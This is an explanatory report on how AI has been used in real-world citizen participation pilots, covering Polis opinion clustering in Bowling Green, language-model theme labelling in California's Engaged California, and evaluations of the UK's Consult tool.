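# What Real-World Pilots of AI in Collective Decisions Have Shown

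## How groups decide and what AI has been asked to do

Citizen participation means involving ordinary people in public decisions beyond voting in elections. A city may ask residents what they think of a building plan, let them vote on part of its budget, or invite a few dozen of them to study a problem over several weekends and recommend an answer. Elected representatives usually keep the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a review by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reports more than 800 processes since 1971 in which a broadly representative group of citizens deliberated on policy.

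Over the past decade or so, governments, civic groups and researchers have tried artificial intelligence at nearly every point in this work. Much of what they have learned comes from pilots, meaning trials with real participants outside the laboratory, whether or not the results are binding. Some tools use fairly simple statistics to group people or comments. Newer ones mostly use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, classify and write it.

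The main reason for trying AI in collective decisions is to save labour. The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and the OECD reports that a consultation with 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. France's national debate of 2019 drew 1.9 million submissions through its website alone. Live discussion is harder to scale. Practitioners generally recommend groups of six to eight people, each with a facilitator, so a thousand people talking at once would need well over a hundred facilitators.

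### Where groups decide

In a public consultation, a government sets the questions and invites comments, and officials decide what to do with the answers. Usually anyone may reply, but the OECD's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process*, a chapter of its 2022 guidelines, says that open calls draw disproportionately from people who are older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. This is self-selection bias, which arises when participants choose themselves and so differ from those who stay away.

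In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. In some places the vote is binding. The result is a sum of separate preferences if residents only vote, but it comes closer to a joint judgement if they discuss the projects first.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to mirror a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers typically send 2,000 to 30,000 invitations to random addresses, then pick from those who accept so that the group matches the population on age, gender, location and similar traits. In late 2024, the organisers of an assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, invited 12,500 residents and selected 30. Over two weekends, the members produced 23 recommendations, with approval above 77%. Because people can ignore the invitation, a lottery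 reduces self-selection but doesn't eliminate it. Assemblies are also slow and expensive for the number of people they involve.

A deliberation platform is a website where many people exchange views, vote on each other's statements or meet in moderated groups. The best-known is Polis, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as an open-source tool that identifies clusters of agreement across large groups. Participants mark short statements with agree, disagree or neutral and can add their own. Taiwan's vTaiwan initiative has used Polis to inform government action, and more than 18,000 people took part in a national consultation that the Finnish innovation fund Sitra ran on it in 2024.

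Organisers often combine these settings. Germany's Forum Against Fakes, a 2024 project on disinformation, paired an assembly of 120 randomly selected citizens with an online platform where the wider public proposed ideas, commented on the assembly's drafts and voted on its final recommendations. Nearly 424,000 people took part online or in person and cast more than 1.5 million votes.

### From views to action

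The OECD guidelines divide public decisions into the stages a government goes through: identifying an issue, formulating a policy, deciding, implementing and evaluating. Dividing the process differently makes it easier to follow what happens to people's views.

1. Gather views, through comments, survey answers, votes or speech.
2. Make sense of them, by sorting, clustering and summarising what people said.
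3. Discuss, so that participants hear each other's reasons and can change their minds.
4. Draft the options, or a group statement, which is a text offered as the shared position of a group.
5. Choose, by applying an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns individual votes or rankings into one collective result.
6. Act, which is when an authority funds, adopts, amends or rejects what the group chose.

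Few processes contain all six steps in this order. In a consultation, the public often takes part only in the first step, and civil servants do the rest. A Polis conversation has little discussion in the everyday sense, since participants respond to statements by voting on them. In an assembly, members may alternate between discussing and drafting several times.

Errors made early tend to affect later steps. If a summary leaves out a complaint that 200 people made, nobody discusses it and it never reaches a ballot. A different problem arises at the last step, where people's input may lead to no action. In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. According to the same review, researchers agree that AI cannot repair a weak link between participation and decisions.

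### Four jobs for AI, and which of them need an agent

Sense-making means using software to sort, cluster and summarise what many participants said, so it belongs to the second step. A typical example is Consult, a tool the UK government's AI incubator built to find themes in consultation responses and show them to analysts on a dashboard.

An AI facilitator works on the third step by managing a live discussion. In 2021 the Chilean Senate and its partners brought 514 citizens together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare. An AI facilitator called Alice, part of Stanford University's deliberation platform, divided the speaking time equally and encouraged quiet participants to join in.

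An AI mediator reads participants' views and drafts text meant to express their common ground. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, collects written opinions, drafts a group statement and revises it after participants criticize the draft. The OECD classifies this system under facilitation, but facilitation and mediation carry different risks. A facilitator affects who gets to speak, whereas a mediator writes the words that a group may adopt as its own.

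An AI representative is an agent that states opinions, ranks options or votes on behalf of a particular person, so it can be used in the gathering, drafting and choosing steps. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes representatives from mediators by how much participants must do themselves. With a mediator, people must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, so human attention limits how many can take part, whereas a representative can continue while its user is away.

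The OECD applies "agentic" to systems that manage a process from end to end, learn, improve themselves and work with people or other agents, all with minimal human input. Most deployed tools don't meet even the core requirement, that the system choose its next action without waiting for a person to ask. Consult processes the responses an analyst gives it and returns themes, and the Habermas Machine produces a draft when a round of opinions is complete. Alice comes closer because it intervenes during a conversation without anyone pressing a button, but its possible actions are fixed in advance.

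Habermolt, the public website that Low and colleagues run, does pass. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps a written memory of the answers. It then checks for open deliberations as often as the user chooses, joins those for which it rates its memory as sufficient, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the candidate group statements. It may also submit its own statement. The user need not know that the deliberation exists. By May 2026 the site had 140 deliberations and 159 agents, which is enough to study but very small compared with a national consultation.

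The public also seems to care whether AI helps people decide or takes their place. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey about AI in democratic processes, people around the world favoured AI that explains, translates and summarises while they make the final decision. They were less keen on AI that decides for them or represents them in deliberation.

Alignment to a group is the degree to which an AI system that drafts or votes for many people does what they want, under a stated rule for combining their differing views. A system's alignment can depend on which rule is used. If 60 residents want a street closed to cars and 40 want it open, a system that backs closure does well under majority rule, but may do badly under a rule that seeks the option fewest people would reject, such as closing the street only at weekends. Researchers disagree about which rule is right.

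### The OECD's 50 uses

The OECD's 2026 review, the broadest survey of the field so far, covers 50 real-world uses of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries and sorts them into nine types by the task the AI performs.

| Type of application | What the tool does | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | Finds themes and clusters in large amounts of text | Cambridge, UK: analysing residents' comments on neighbourhood design |
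| Virtual assistance | Answers questions in ordinary language | Bogotá: a chatbot, reachable on WhatsApp, for the city's participation platform |
| Translation | Translates text automatically, in some cases into sign language | The Conference on the Future of Europe: contributions in 24 languages |
| Transcription | Turns speech into text and text into speech | Lugano: about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles |
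| Facilitation | Supports live discussion and brings out common ground | Chile: sharing out speaking time among 514 citizens |
| Moderation | Filters spam, hate speech and fake contributions | Slovakia: shielding the president's social media accounts |
| Simulation | Generates images or scenarios of possible outcomes | Helsinki: redesigning three streets closed to summer traffic |
| Participation architecture | Structures a whole online space for constructive dialogue | Finland: the national consultation on Polis |
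| Information development | Drafts and adapts text, images and video | Swindon, UK: turning council documents into an easy-to-read format |

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that co-financed the review, gives the counts. Sense-making is the most common type with 15 uses, followed by virtual assistance with nine and translation with eight. The other six types have between two and four each. The counts add up to 50, so each use presumably appears once, under its main function, although many tools have several functions, according to both publications.

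Most of these uses are support work. The three most common types account for 32 of the 50 uses, and they help officials read and help residents find their way around or understand one another. The nine types include no separate category for AI that casts or counts votes, picks a winner, drafts statements of common ground or represents a person.

The OECD describes existing applications of AI agents to participation as "very limited". It treats agents that citizens own and configure, and that voice their owners' opinions, as a future development. Habermolt was already running when an OECD committee approved the review in June 2026, but it is a research team's website, so its existence doesn't contradict the OECD's account. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's brief likewise describes agentic systems as "still limited" in this area, though the foundation expects that they will soon be able to support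 civil servants through an entire participation process.

The OECD warns that its findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. Its staff found the cases through desk research, which depends on what people chose to write about, so failed trials and quiet back-office use are probably underrepresented. The 15 sense-making cases out of 50 therefore do not mean that 30% of all such AI is used for sense-making. The top of the ranking is somewhat more reliable, because the OECD notes that a separate analysis of 31 participation platforms fits the same pattern.

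### Experiments, replays, pilots and services

The review groups one-off tests with permanent services. That is fine for counting applications, but a good result means different things depending on the kind of study that produced it.

In a laboratory experiment, researchers recruit the participants, set the questions and control who gets the AI. The original test of the Habermas Machine was one, although its 5,734 UK participants took part online. On average, they preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, but no public decision depended on what they said.

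A replay study reruns a past vote or deliberation on stored data, with AI replacing some of the people or steps. Low and colleagues did this with ten deliberations from their own platform. They compared ten ways of turning the same stored opinions into one statement, and had two language models score each statement on how well it represented the participants and how specific it was. Replays are inexpensive and allow comparisons that would exhaust real participants. But Low and colleagues did not ask any of the original participants to judge the statements produced from their opinions.

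The Deschutes assembly is an example of a non-binding pilot. Residents spent two weekends on a problem in their county and produced advice, while an AI platform from the non-profit Cortico supported the facilitators with transcription, analysis and drafting. A pilot can also be binding, as when a city tries a new tool in a participatory budget and has committed to funding the winning projects.

Routine deployment means that the tool is part of an ordinary service. For example, New York City's Civic Engagement Commission runs a participation website with built-in automatic translation, so residents can read and contribute in their own languages on any topic. But the OECD found that governments still mostly adopt AI for participation ad hoc or through pilots, and that local governments are leading adoption.

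## Finding points of agreement from thousands of votes

Polis, which Taiwan and Finland have used for national consultations, looks for points of agreement using only people's votes on submitted statements. It doesn't analyse the text, so the same method would work on pictures or audio. Large language models, if used at all, sort and summarise the statements afterwards for human readers. Bowling Green, Kentucky, used both Polis and language models in early 2025, when nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on ideas for the area's future. Over half the ideas won at least 80% agreement. Some of that agreement probably reflects what residents want, but some of it comes from how Polis works.

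### From votes to opinion groups

The organizer of a Polis conversation writes an opening question and usually some "seed" statements to start it off. Participants vote on one statement at a time. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found medians of 332 participants, 128 statements and 23 seeds per conversation.

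Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, the developers' own account of the method, describe how the software processes the votes:

1. It records them in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. The table is sparse, meaning that many cells are empty, because most people vote on only some of the statements.
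2. It fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out participants who have voted fewer than seven times.
3. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the two directions along which people's votes vary most and places each person accordingly, so that people who vote alike tend to end up close together. Those with few votes would bunch in the middle, since their rows consist mostly of averages. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements moves twice as far out.
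4. It divides the map into opinion groups. A clustering algorithm called k-means tries two, three, four and five groups, and the software keeps the number that separates people most cleanly.

Taiwan's 2015 conversation about Uber is the developers' main example. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and after moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The software found two groups, one for Uber and one against. They disagreed about whether Uber was regulated enough, but both wanted fair rules and compulsory liability insurance. The map was rough, since its two dimensions captured only about 28% of the variation in votes.

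### Scoring agreement across groups

Ranking statements by their overall share of agree votes would let a large group outvote a small one. Polis therefore also computes a score for agreement across groups. For each group, it adds one to the number of agree votes on a statement and two to the total number of votes, divides the first sum by the second, and multiplies the results for all the groups. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, explains that the added numbers give a group that has not voted yet a neutral value of one half and prevent division by zero.

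Suppose there is a group of 100 people and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agrees in group of 100 | Agrees in group of 20 | Overall agreement | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 80 | 10 | 90/120 = 75% | 81/102 × 11/22 = 0.40 |
| Statement Y | 65 | 14 | 79/120 = 66% | 66/102 × 15/22 = 0.44 |

X is more popular, but Y has the higher cross-group score because only half the smaller group supports X. The score is a product with one factor per group, whatever the group's size, so members of small groups have more influence. One more agree vote for Y from the group of 20 would raise its score by about 7%, compared with 1.5% for one more from the group of 100.

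This protection for minorities can push a statement up the Polis ranking even when most of the larger group does not approve it. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two groups that make up 70% and 30% of the voters, and a statement that 60% of all voters approve. If both groups approve it at the same 60% rate, the product of the two rates is 0.36 (leaving out the small added numbers). If everyone in the smaller group approves it but only 43% of the larger group does, the product rises to 0.43, so Polis would rank the second pattern higher. Remesh, another deliberation platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group and would rank the first pattern higher. When organisers choose a platform, they make a value judgement, perhaps unknowingly, about which pattern is better "common ground".

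The score also depends on how the software divides people into groups, as the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. If it had grouped the same 120 people differently, X might have won. Polis always looks for at least two groups, even when opinion has no real division. Each calculation also starts from the previous one, so the order of votes can affect the result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, keeping the other settings the same, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Gelauff does not claim that the new groupings are more accurate, and recommends that organisers run their own analysis once voting ends.

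Some researchers would change the method itself. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, doubts that the standard clustering objective suits deliberation and points to algorithms that aim for fair representation. Blair and colleagues would use many divisions of participants instead of one. They split participants into those who approve a given statement and those who don't, check how well another statement does on both sides, and average over all such splits. In their experiments, these scores were significantly more robust to missing votes than Polis's. There is also some evidence from a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), cited by Gelauff, in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a different voting-based method than by the one from Polis.

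### The Bowling Green conversation

Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, expects to grow from about 143,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, the elected head of the county government, had already asked around 100 local leaders to help plan for this. To reach more people, the county worked with the Computational Democracy Project, Innovation Engine (a local strategy firm) and Jigsaw (a technology incubator within Google). On their website, What Could BG Be?, anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could answer one open question. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, the question was what they wanted to see in the community over the next 25 years. The site was open from 14 February to 17 March 2025, with the final week reserved for voting.

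Jigsaw's Sensemaker, a set of open-source tools built on Google's Gemini models, then analysed the results. According to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, the software prompts Gemini to identify topics and subtopics and to sort every statement into them. Gemini then summarises each subtopic using only the statements in it, and writes an overview from those summaries. Sensemaker uses participants' vote counts to find agreement and disagreement within a subtopic, so the language model affects how statements are grouped and described but doesn't determine the agreement rates.

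The headline figures come from several organisations, most of which were involved in the project. The most precise are in *We Asked. You answered*, the public report that the design studio Polygraph built with Innovation Engine. Others are in *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*, a Google Cloud customer story.

| Figure | Value | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,890 | Polygraph; Google Cloud gives "7,700+" |
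| Votes | 1,034,868 | Polygraph |
| Unique ideas | 3,940 | Google Cloud and Jigsaw |
| Topics | 12, with 70 subtopics | Google Cloud |
| Ideas with over 80% agreement | "Well over half" | Gorman, in the Google Cloud story |
| Analysis time saved | 28 days on average | Local leaders, in a survey that Jigsaw reports |

The last figure, 28 days, is the weakest. Google Cloud presents it as a result and Apolitical credits it to the project team, but Jigsaw's guide shows that it is an average of local leaders' estimates of how long the work would have taken. The claim that Sensemaker produced a report "in minutes" covers only the automated part. People still had to moderate the statements, and the public report includes advice to verify its conclusions before using them to make decisions.

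The number of ideas on a topic is also easy to misread, because it doesn't show how many people want something or how badly they want it. Gorman pointed to 330 ideas for entertainment venues and activities, more than for any other subject, as useful for setting priorities. But moderators had removed many duplicates, so the count reflects how many different suggestions people made.

### Who turned up

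Jigsaw calls the conversation the largest town hall in United States history. Gelauff's data include a larger Polis conversation, held by a German political movement in 2018 with more than 33,000 participants. Several accounts say that one in ten Bowling Green residents took part, but that figure compares participants from the whole county, and possibly beyond, with the city's population. Turnout was about 5.5% of the county's 143,000 people. Even this is approximate, because Polis normally identifies people by a browser cookie and may count someone who uses two devices twice.

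Nobody knows how closely the participants resembled the county. Darshana Narayanan, who managed the project locally for the Computational Democracy Project, told a local newspaper that it was hard to tell who was missing because the site did not collect demographic information (Horowitz, *BG 2050*, 2025). Lukensmeyer nevertheless writes in *Democracy in Practice* (2026) that the participants' demographics "closely mirrored the community". The basis for that claim is unclear, since the project stored no demographic data, according to the public report.

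The organisers reply that they worked hard to reach people who usually stay away. Volunteers went to churches, mosques and community spaces, handed out material in several languages, and paid particular attention to immigrants and rural residents. By comparison, Gorman told Woodruff and Carlson (2025), in *How a Kentucky community is using AI to help people find common ground*, a town hall meeting might draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. A resident in the same report said she liked being able to take part before work or on a lunch break. It seems very likely that the website reached a wider public than a meeting would have. But outreach efforts don't show who took part, and if a group stays away, its opposition cannot lower any cross-group score.

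Finland's 2024 consultation drew over twice as many people as Bowling Green's, but its roughly 18,000 participants were only about 0.3% of the country's 5.6 million people. In both cases, we can't infer much from the share who took part about whether they had the same views as everyone else. Comparing Finnish results over time is even harder because Voxit, the Finnish version of Polis, has since changed the software it uses to calculate opinion groups.

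Another option is to recruit the participants. After Bowling Green, Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, started We the People, a series of conversations about American beliefs. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports more than 2,500 participants, or about five or six for each of the 435 congressional districts. That spreads participation across the country, although so few people cannot represent the roughly 750,000 in a district. Participants write freely and respond to one another, then vote on propositions that AI generates from their conversations, whereas in Bowling Green people voted on their neighbours' own ideas.

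Organisers can also recruit a sample and keep the usual Polis format. *Polis 2.0*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, describes a conversation about AI with more than 1,000 Americans recruited to match the population on traits such as gender, region and income. The sample still had slightly too many Democrats and too few people aged 18 to 24, but the organisers could see and report those gaps, which the organisers in Bowling Green could not do.

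### Which statements people saw

The average participant in Bowling Green voted about 131 times, which is a lot for an online survey but covers only about 3% of the 3,940 ideas. Low coverage is normal when organisers admit many new statements. In the open-ended conversations that Gelauff studied, the median participant voted on 15% of the statements available. How Polis chooses which statements to show therefore matters.

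Polis picks statements at random, but with unequal chances. The weight of each statement is

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here a is the share of agree votes and p the share of passes, both adjusted for small numbers as in the cross-group score. E measures how strongly the statement helps separate people on the map, and S is the number of votes it has. The last factor starts at 9 for a new statement and falls towards 1, so new statements get an early chance.

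The formula favours agreement over disagreement. With E held equal, a statement whose ten votes are all agrees gets 121 times the weight of one whose ten votes are all disagrees. If the first few voters dislike a proposal, most later participants may never see it. Small and colleagues intended the formula to build consensus and make good use of people's time, and it probably makes the experience more pleasant. But participants see statements that tend to draw more agreement than the full set their neighbours wrote.

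This rule may not have applied throughout the Bowling Green conversation. Gelauff found that a bug gave all statements equal weight from March 2025 to July 2026, and the conversation ended on 17 March 2025. Comparing conversations from before and after the bug appeared could show how much the weighting matters. For now the evidence is only indirect. Across Gelauff's conversations, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. The share was 80% with a minimum of one such vote and 84% with a minimum of fifty, so the high share does not seem to come mainly from leaving out statements with few votes.

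Moderators also decide what people see. By early March, Bowling Green's participants had submitted about 5,500 statements and moderators had kept nearly 3,500, removing the rest mainly because they repeated others. Removing duplicates makes sense when people have limited time, but a moderator must judge whether a sharper version of a complaint is the same complaint. Small and colleagues accept that moderation can introduce bias and that the platform depends on well-meaning moderators. The Computational Democracy Project's guide for organisers also discusses the danger of engineering false consensus.

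In Gelauff's data, statements that moderators removed after at least ten other people had voted had 9 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements that stayed. Most of the difference came from people passing, and the increase in disagreement was not statistically significant. This suggests that moderators mostly remove unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones, but the comparison excludes statements they rejected before anyone voted.

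### A question that is easy to agree on

Bowling Green asked people what they wanted without giving them a budget or requiring them to choose between ideas. Popular ideas included more specialist healthcare nearby, protection for historic buildings and better use of empty commercial space. Few people have a reason to vote against any of these until they see the cost. Woodruff and Carlson noted that some priorities were in tension. They spoke to a dairy farmer worried about losing farmland to new housing and a homeowner who wanted more affordable homes. A participant could agree with both and leave planners to resolve the conflict.

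The choice of question partly follows from the method. Small and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions, leading questions and questions that ask people to rank options, and say that a prompt can be as general as asking what problems people face. Bowling Green's open question still drew some controversy. One common topic was a local Fairness Ordinance, the usual name in Kentucky for a law against discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity. Gorman attributes the high agreement to the fact that people did not know who had proposed an idea, so they judged it without thinking about the author's politics. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by running a version with names attached.

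The Uber conversation is better evidence that Polis can find agreement in a real dispute, because the organisers invited both taxi drivers and Uber drivers. It also shows how much wording matters, since members of the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. People who write statements for a vote may learn to prefer milder wording. In Gelauff's data, 84% of participants' statements won majority agreement, compared with 70% of the organisers' opening statements. Gelauff leaves open whether participants were adapting to what they saw or organisers were more willing to include divisive statements.

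Agreement is so common on Polis that Bowling Green's result is less surprising than it sounds. Its 80% threshold is stricter than the simple majority in Gelauff's figures, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a high rate of agreement on a list of wishes is weak evidence that residents would agree on a plan. Asking the same people to choose between popular ideas that need the same land or money would give stronger evidence.

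### Whether popular statements amount to consensus

In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) objects to calling this consensus. She describes a Dutch civic association that dropped Polis after one experiment. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw no meaningful connection between the statements the software had identified as consensus, and thought real consensus required people to talk in person. Connor argues that Polis creates "illusions of consensus" by presenting a pattern in separate votes as something the public worked out together.

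Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, defended its lack of replies in a 2022 discussion that Connor analyses. He said that most people on social media read and only a few write, whereas voting takes so little effort that nearly everyone can contribute. This is a good argument for wide participation, but it doesn't address Connor's criticism, because everyone can vote without ever having to respond to an objection.

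Small and colleagues offer a better answer by describing the output of Polis as a map for use in later stages. In Taiwan, face-to-face dialogue came between the online conversation and the law. In Bowling Green, groups of local volunteers had the job of turning the results into recommendations. A list of popular statements can be a good agenda for such meetings, where people have to deal with the costs and conflicts that the voting left out.

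## Sorting thousands of written comments

Bowling Green's residents voted on one another's ideas, but most consultations collect comments without votes. Their only numbers are counts of how many comments raise each theme. If a language model assigns the themes, those counts depend on its labels, and each label it misses leaves a person out of that theme's total.

California has described this kind of work in unusual detail. Its Office of Data and Innovation runs Engaged California, a programme for online public discussion. In the programme's second exercise, 1,469 state employees left 2,477 comments over ten weeks in 2025, suggesting how to make government more efficient.

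### How California labelled the comments

The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* sets out the procedure:

1. Researchers sorted a random sample of comments by hand and built the first list of categories from it. The final list had 10 themes and 65 subthemes.
2. A large language model applied the categories to the remaining comments. One comment could receive several labels.
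3. Data engineers compared the model's labels with the researchers' and checked random samples. They also searched the whole dataset for themes that the model used too often or that overlapped heavily.
4. The team looked for patterns in the errors and revised the prompt, for instance by making the names and definitions of the themes more descriptive.
5. Staff labelled the remaining edge cases by hand.

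The office recommends having people create categories first because these give the model context. But a sample can miss rare subjects. If ten of the 2,477 comments raise a problem, a random sample of 200 has about a 43% chance of missing all ten. The problem then gets no category unless someone notices it later.

Most comments received four or fewer subthemes, but the model sometimes gave a single comment all 65. The office says this happened when the model couldn't determine how to handle a comment, though it can't be sure exactly why. One plausible reason is that the model could apply any number of labels, so it was free to apply all of them to a confusing comment. Staff noted what these comments had in common and added detail and context to the prompt. Uncorrected, the error would have distorted small subthemes most. Five such comments would add five to every subtheme's count, an increase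 of about 1% for a subtheme with 400 comments but 50% for one with ten. These errors are easier to spot than a single wrong label on a comment.

The office originally planned to report the most popular solutions. Engaged California's *What we heard*, the public page for the exercise, told employees they could "share, refine, and rank ideas". Staff wrote a prompt to extract problems and solutions from each comment so they could count which solutions came up most often. But employees wrote long answers full of background, feelings, acronyms and internal names for systems, and many had more than one idea.

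To count solutions, someone has to decide when two of them are the same. Suppose one employee wants a single online form for all state grants, and another wants agencies to share data so that applicants needn't type it twice. A loose rule would merge these into a solution neither person proposed, while a strict rule would leave most solutions with a count of one. The office gave up the ranking and published the comments organised by theme. That was probably the right decision, though a theme shows only what people wrote about, so two employees who want opposite changes to hiring rules both add one to "recruitment, hiring and retention".

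Even the order of the themes is uncertain. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *State employees share ideas on making California government more efficient* (2026) lists communication first among the top three, ahead of recruitment and process improvement. *"Engaged California" Deliberative Democracy Survey Results* (2026), from ACSS, an association of state supervisors, puts recruitment first and communication third, and says it ordered its list by number of ideas. The office may not have ranked its three. State staff were later responsible for setting priorities. *Turning Engaged California ideas into future state projects*, by Thai, Vang and Yan, describes a framework that state employees on a fellowship built to help the office choose among the ideas.

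### The wildfire pilot and the statewide exercise

Engaged California began in February 2025 with survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires. More than 8,000 people had signed up by August, according to *Sign up now to create a more efficient, effective, and engaged government* (2025), from CalHR, the state's human resources department. The Miami Herald reports that more than 900 people affected by the fires made over 1,300 comments and then compared 19 policy options. If both counts of people are right, about one in nine of those who signed up went on to take part.

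The wildfire pilot did produce priorities, because people compared options on a short list and nobody had to infer a ranking from free text. This suggests that organisers who want a ranking should use the comments to write the options, then ask participants to vote on them.

In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) praises the pilot for its civil discussion and for recommendations that staff could trace to participants' own words. He also thinks that a brief exchange of written comments can't settle difficult trade-offs, and he wants more representative recruitment and payment for participants. According to the author note on an article by Marino and Weinberg (2026), Weinberg helped design the programme, so his criticisms are probably more informative than his praise.

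The third exercise was the first open to every Californian. Its questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July, with small group discussions afterwards, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Language models again had two jobs, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. They answered staff's questions about the comments as they came in and helped to categorise everything for the final report. A dashboard showed staff which regions and industries they were not hearing from, and the state released the raw data for independent analysis.

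Governor Gavin Newsom announced the report on 13 October 2026. Its results page, also called Engaged California's *What we heard*, puts participation at over 2,700, or about 0.007% of the state's roughly 39 million residents, a far smaller share than in Bowling Green. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a news report based on the governor's announcement, three themes drew the strongest support:

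- holding AI companies accountable for harm
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
- setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely.

None of the three is specifically about jobs, although the questionnaire covered AI's effects on work. Open questions are useful partly because people can change the subject. But the news report doesn't define "support". It could mean the number of comments on a theme, answers to survey questions or agreement in the live discussions, and these might not give the same top three.

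### Consult's test in Scotland

Unlike California's procedure, the UK government's Consult tool starts by generating proposed themes from all the responses to a question. Officials edit the list, and a language model then uses it to label the responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this process on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four officials worked on the themes, then six checked the labels on every response and corrected those they disagreed with.

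The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of the right labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Makinson and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each response, treating the reviewer's labels as correct, and averaged the scores. For example, if a reviewer thinks a response contains themes A and C, and Consult finds only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Consult averaged 0.76, and reviewers left its labels unchanged on 60% of responses. In an earlier test, two human reviewers had scored 0.81 against each other and chosen identical labels 62% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the task, since people also differ about which themes a comment contains.

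Consult was much worse at recognising that a theme was missing from the list. Both Consult and the reviewers could label a response "Other" if it gave a reason that no theme covered. Consult did so 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", the reviewer also removed the label "No Reason Given", so Consult had often recorded people as giving no reason when the reviewer could see one.

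Some of those 793 labels were mistakes or were used to record general negative feeling. Others were real themes, and reviewers later found that Consult had included most of these in a longer list but dropped them when it shortened the list. Reviewers concluded that they should have changed the original themes less, and the evaluation recommends keeping more of the long list.

Makinson and colleagues argue that these errors hardly matter for policy because the ranking of themes was nearly the same with either set of labels. Themes moved by only about one place on average, but on four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. On the question the evaluation uses as its example, Consult and the reviewers disagreed about the most common theme, which would matter to an official who reads only the first line of a summary. Consult counted 318 responses for one theme and 277 for another,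 while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

### Later tests, and the effect of seeing the AI's answer first

Later UK evaluations report higher scores. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes Consult's work on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tests a separate tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The tool runs language models several times and keeps a label only if most runs produce it.

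| Test | Did reviewers see the AI's labels first? | F1, AI against people | F1, people against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test |
| Water sector review | Not stated | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Transport, past data | No | 0.75 | Only for some questions |
| Transport, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | Only for some questions |

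The transport results show why the second column matters. The tool scored 0.75 when compared with analysts who had worked without it, and 0.93 when compared with people who started from its labels and corrected them. Part of the gap may come from the two tests using different questions. But reviewers are also likely to leave a reasonable label alone, even if they would have chosen a different one.

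Having reviewers start from the AI's labels also weakens the Incubator for AI's headline finding that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. Suppose two reviewers start with the same AI labels and each independently changes the labels on 20% of responses. Each matches the AI on 80% of responses, but both keep the AI's labels on only 64%. Unless they make the same changes, they will agree with the AI more than with each other, regardless of the AI's accuracy. The two agreement figures behind the finding also come from different phases of the evaluation, and officials revised the themes between those phases.

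For the water review, the government reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult because it had two chances to match and each group had only one. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and show a much smaller advantage.

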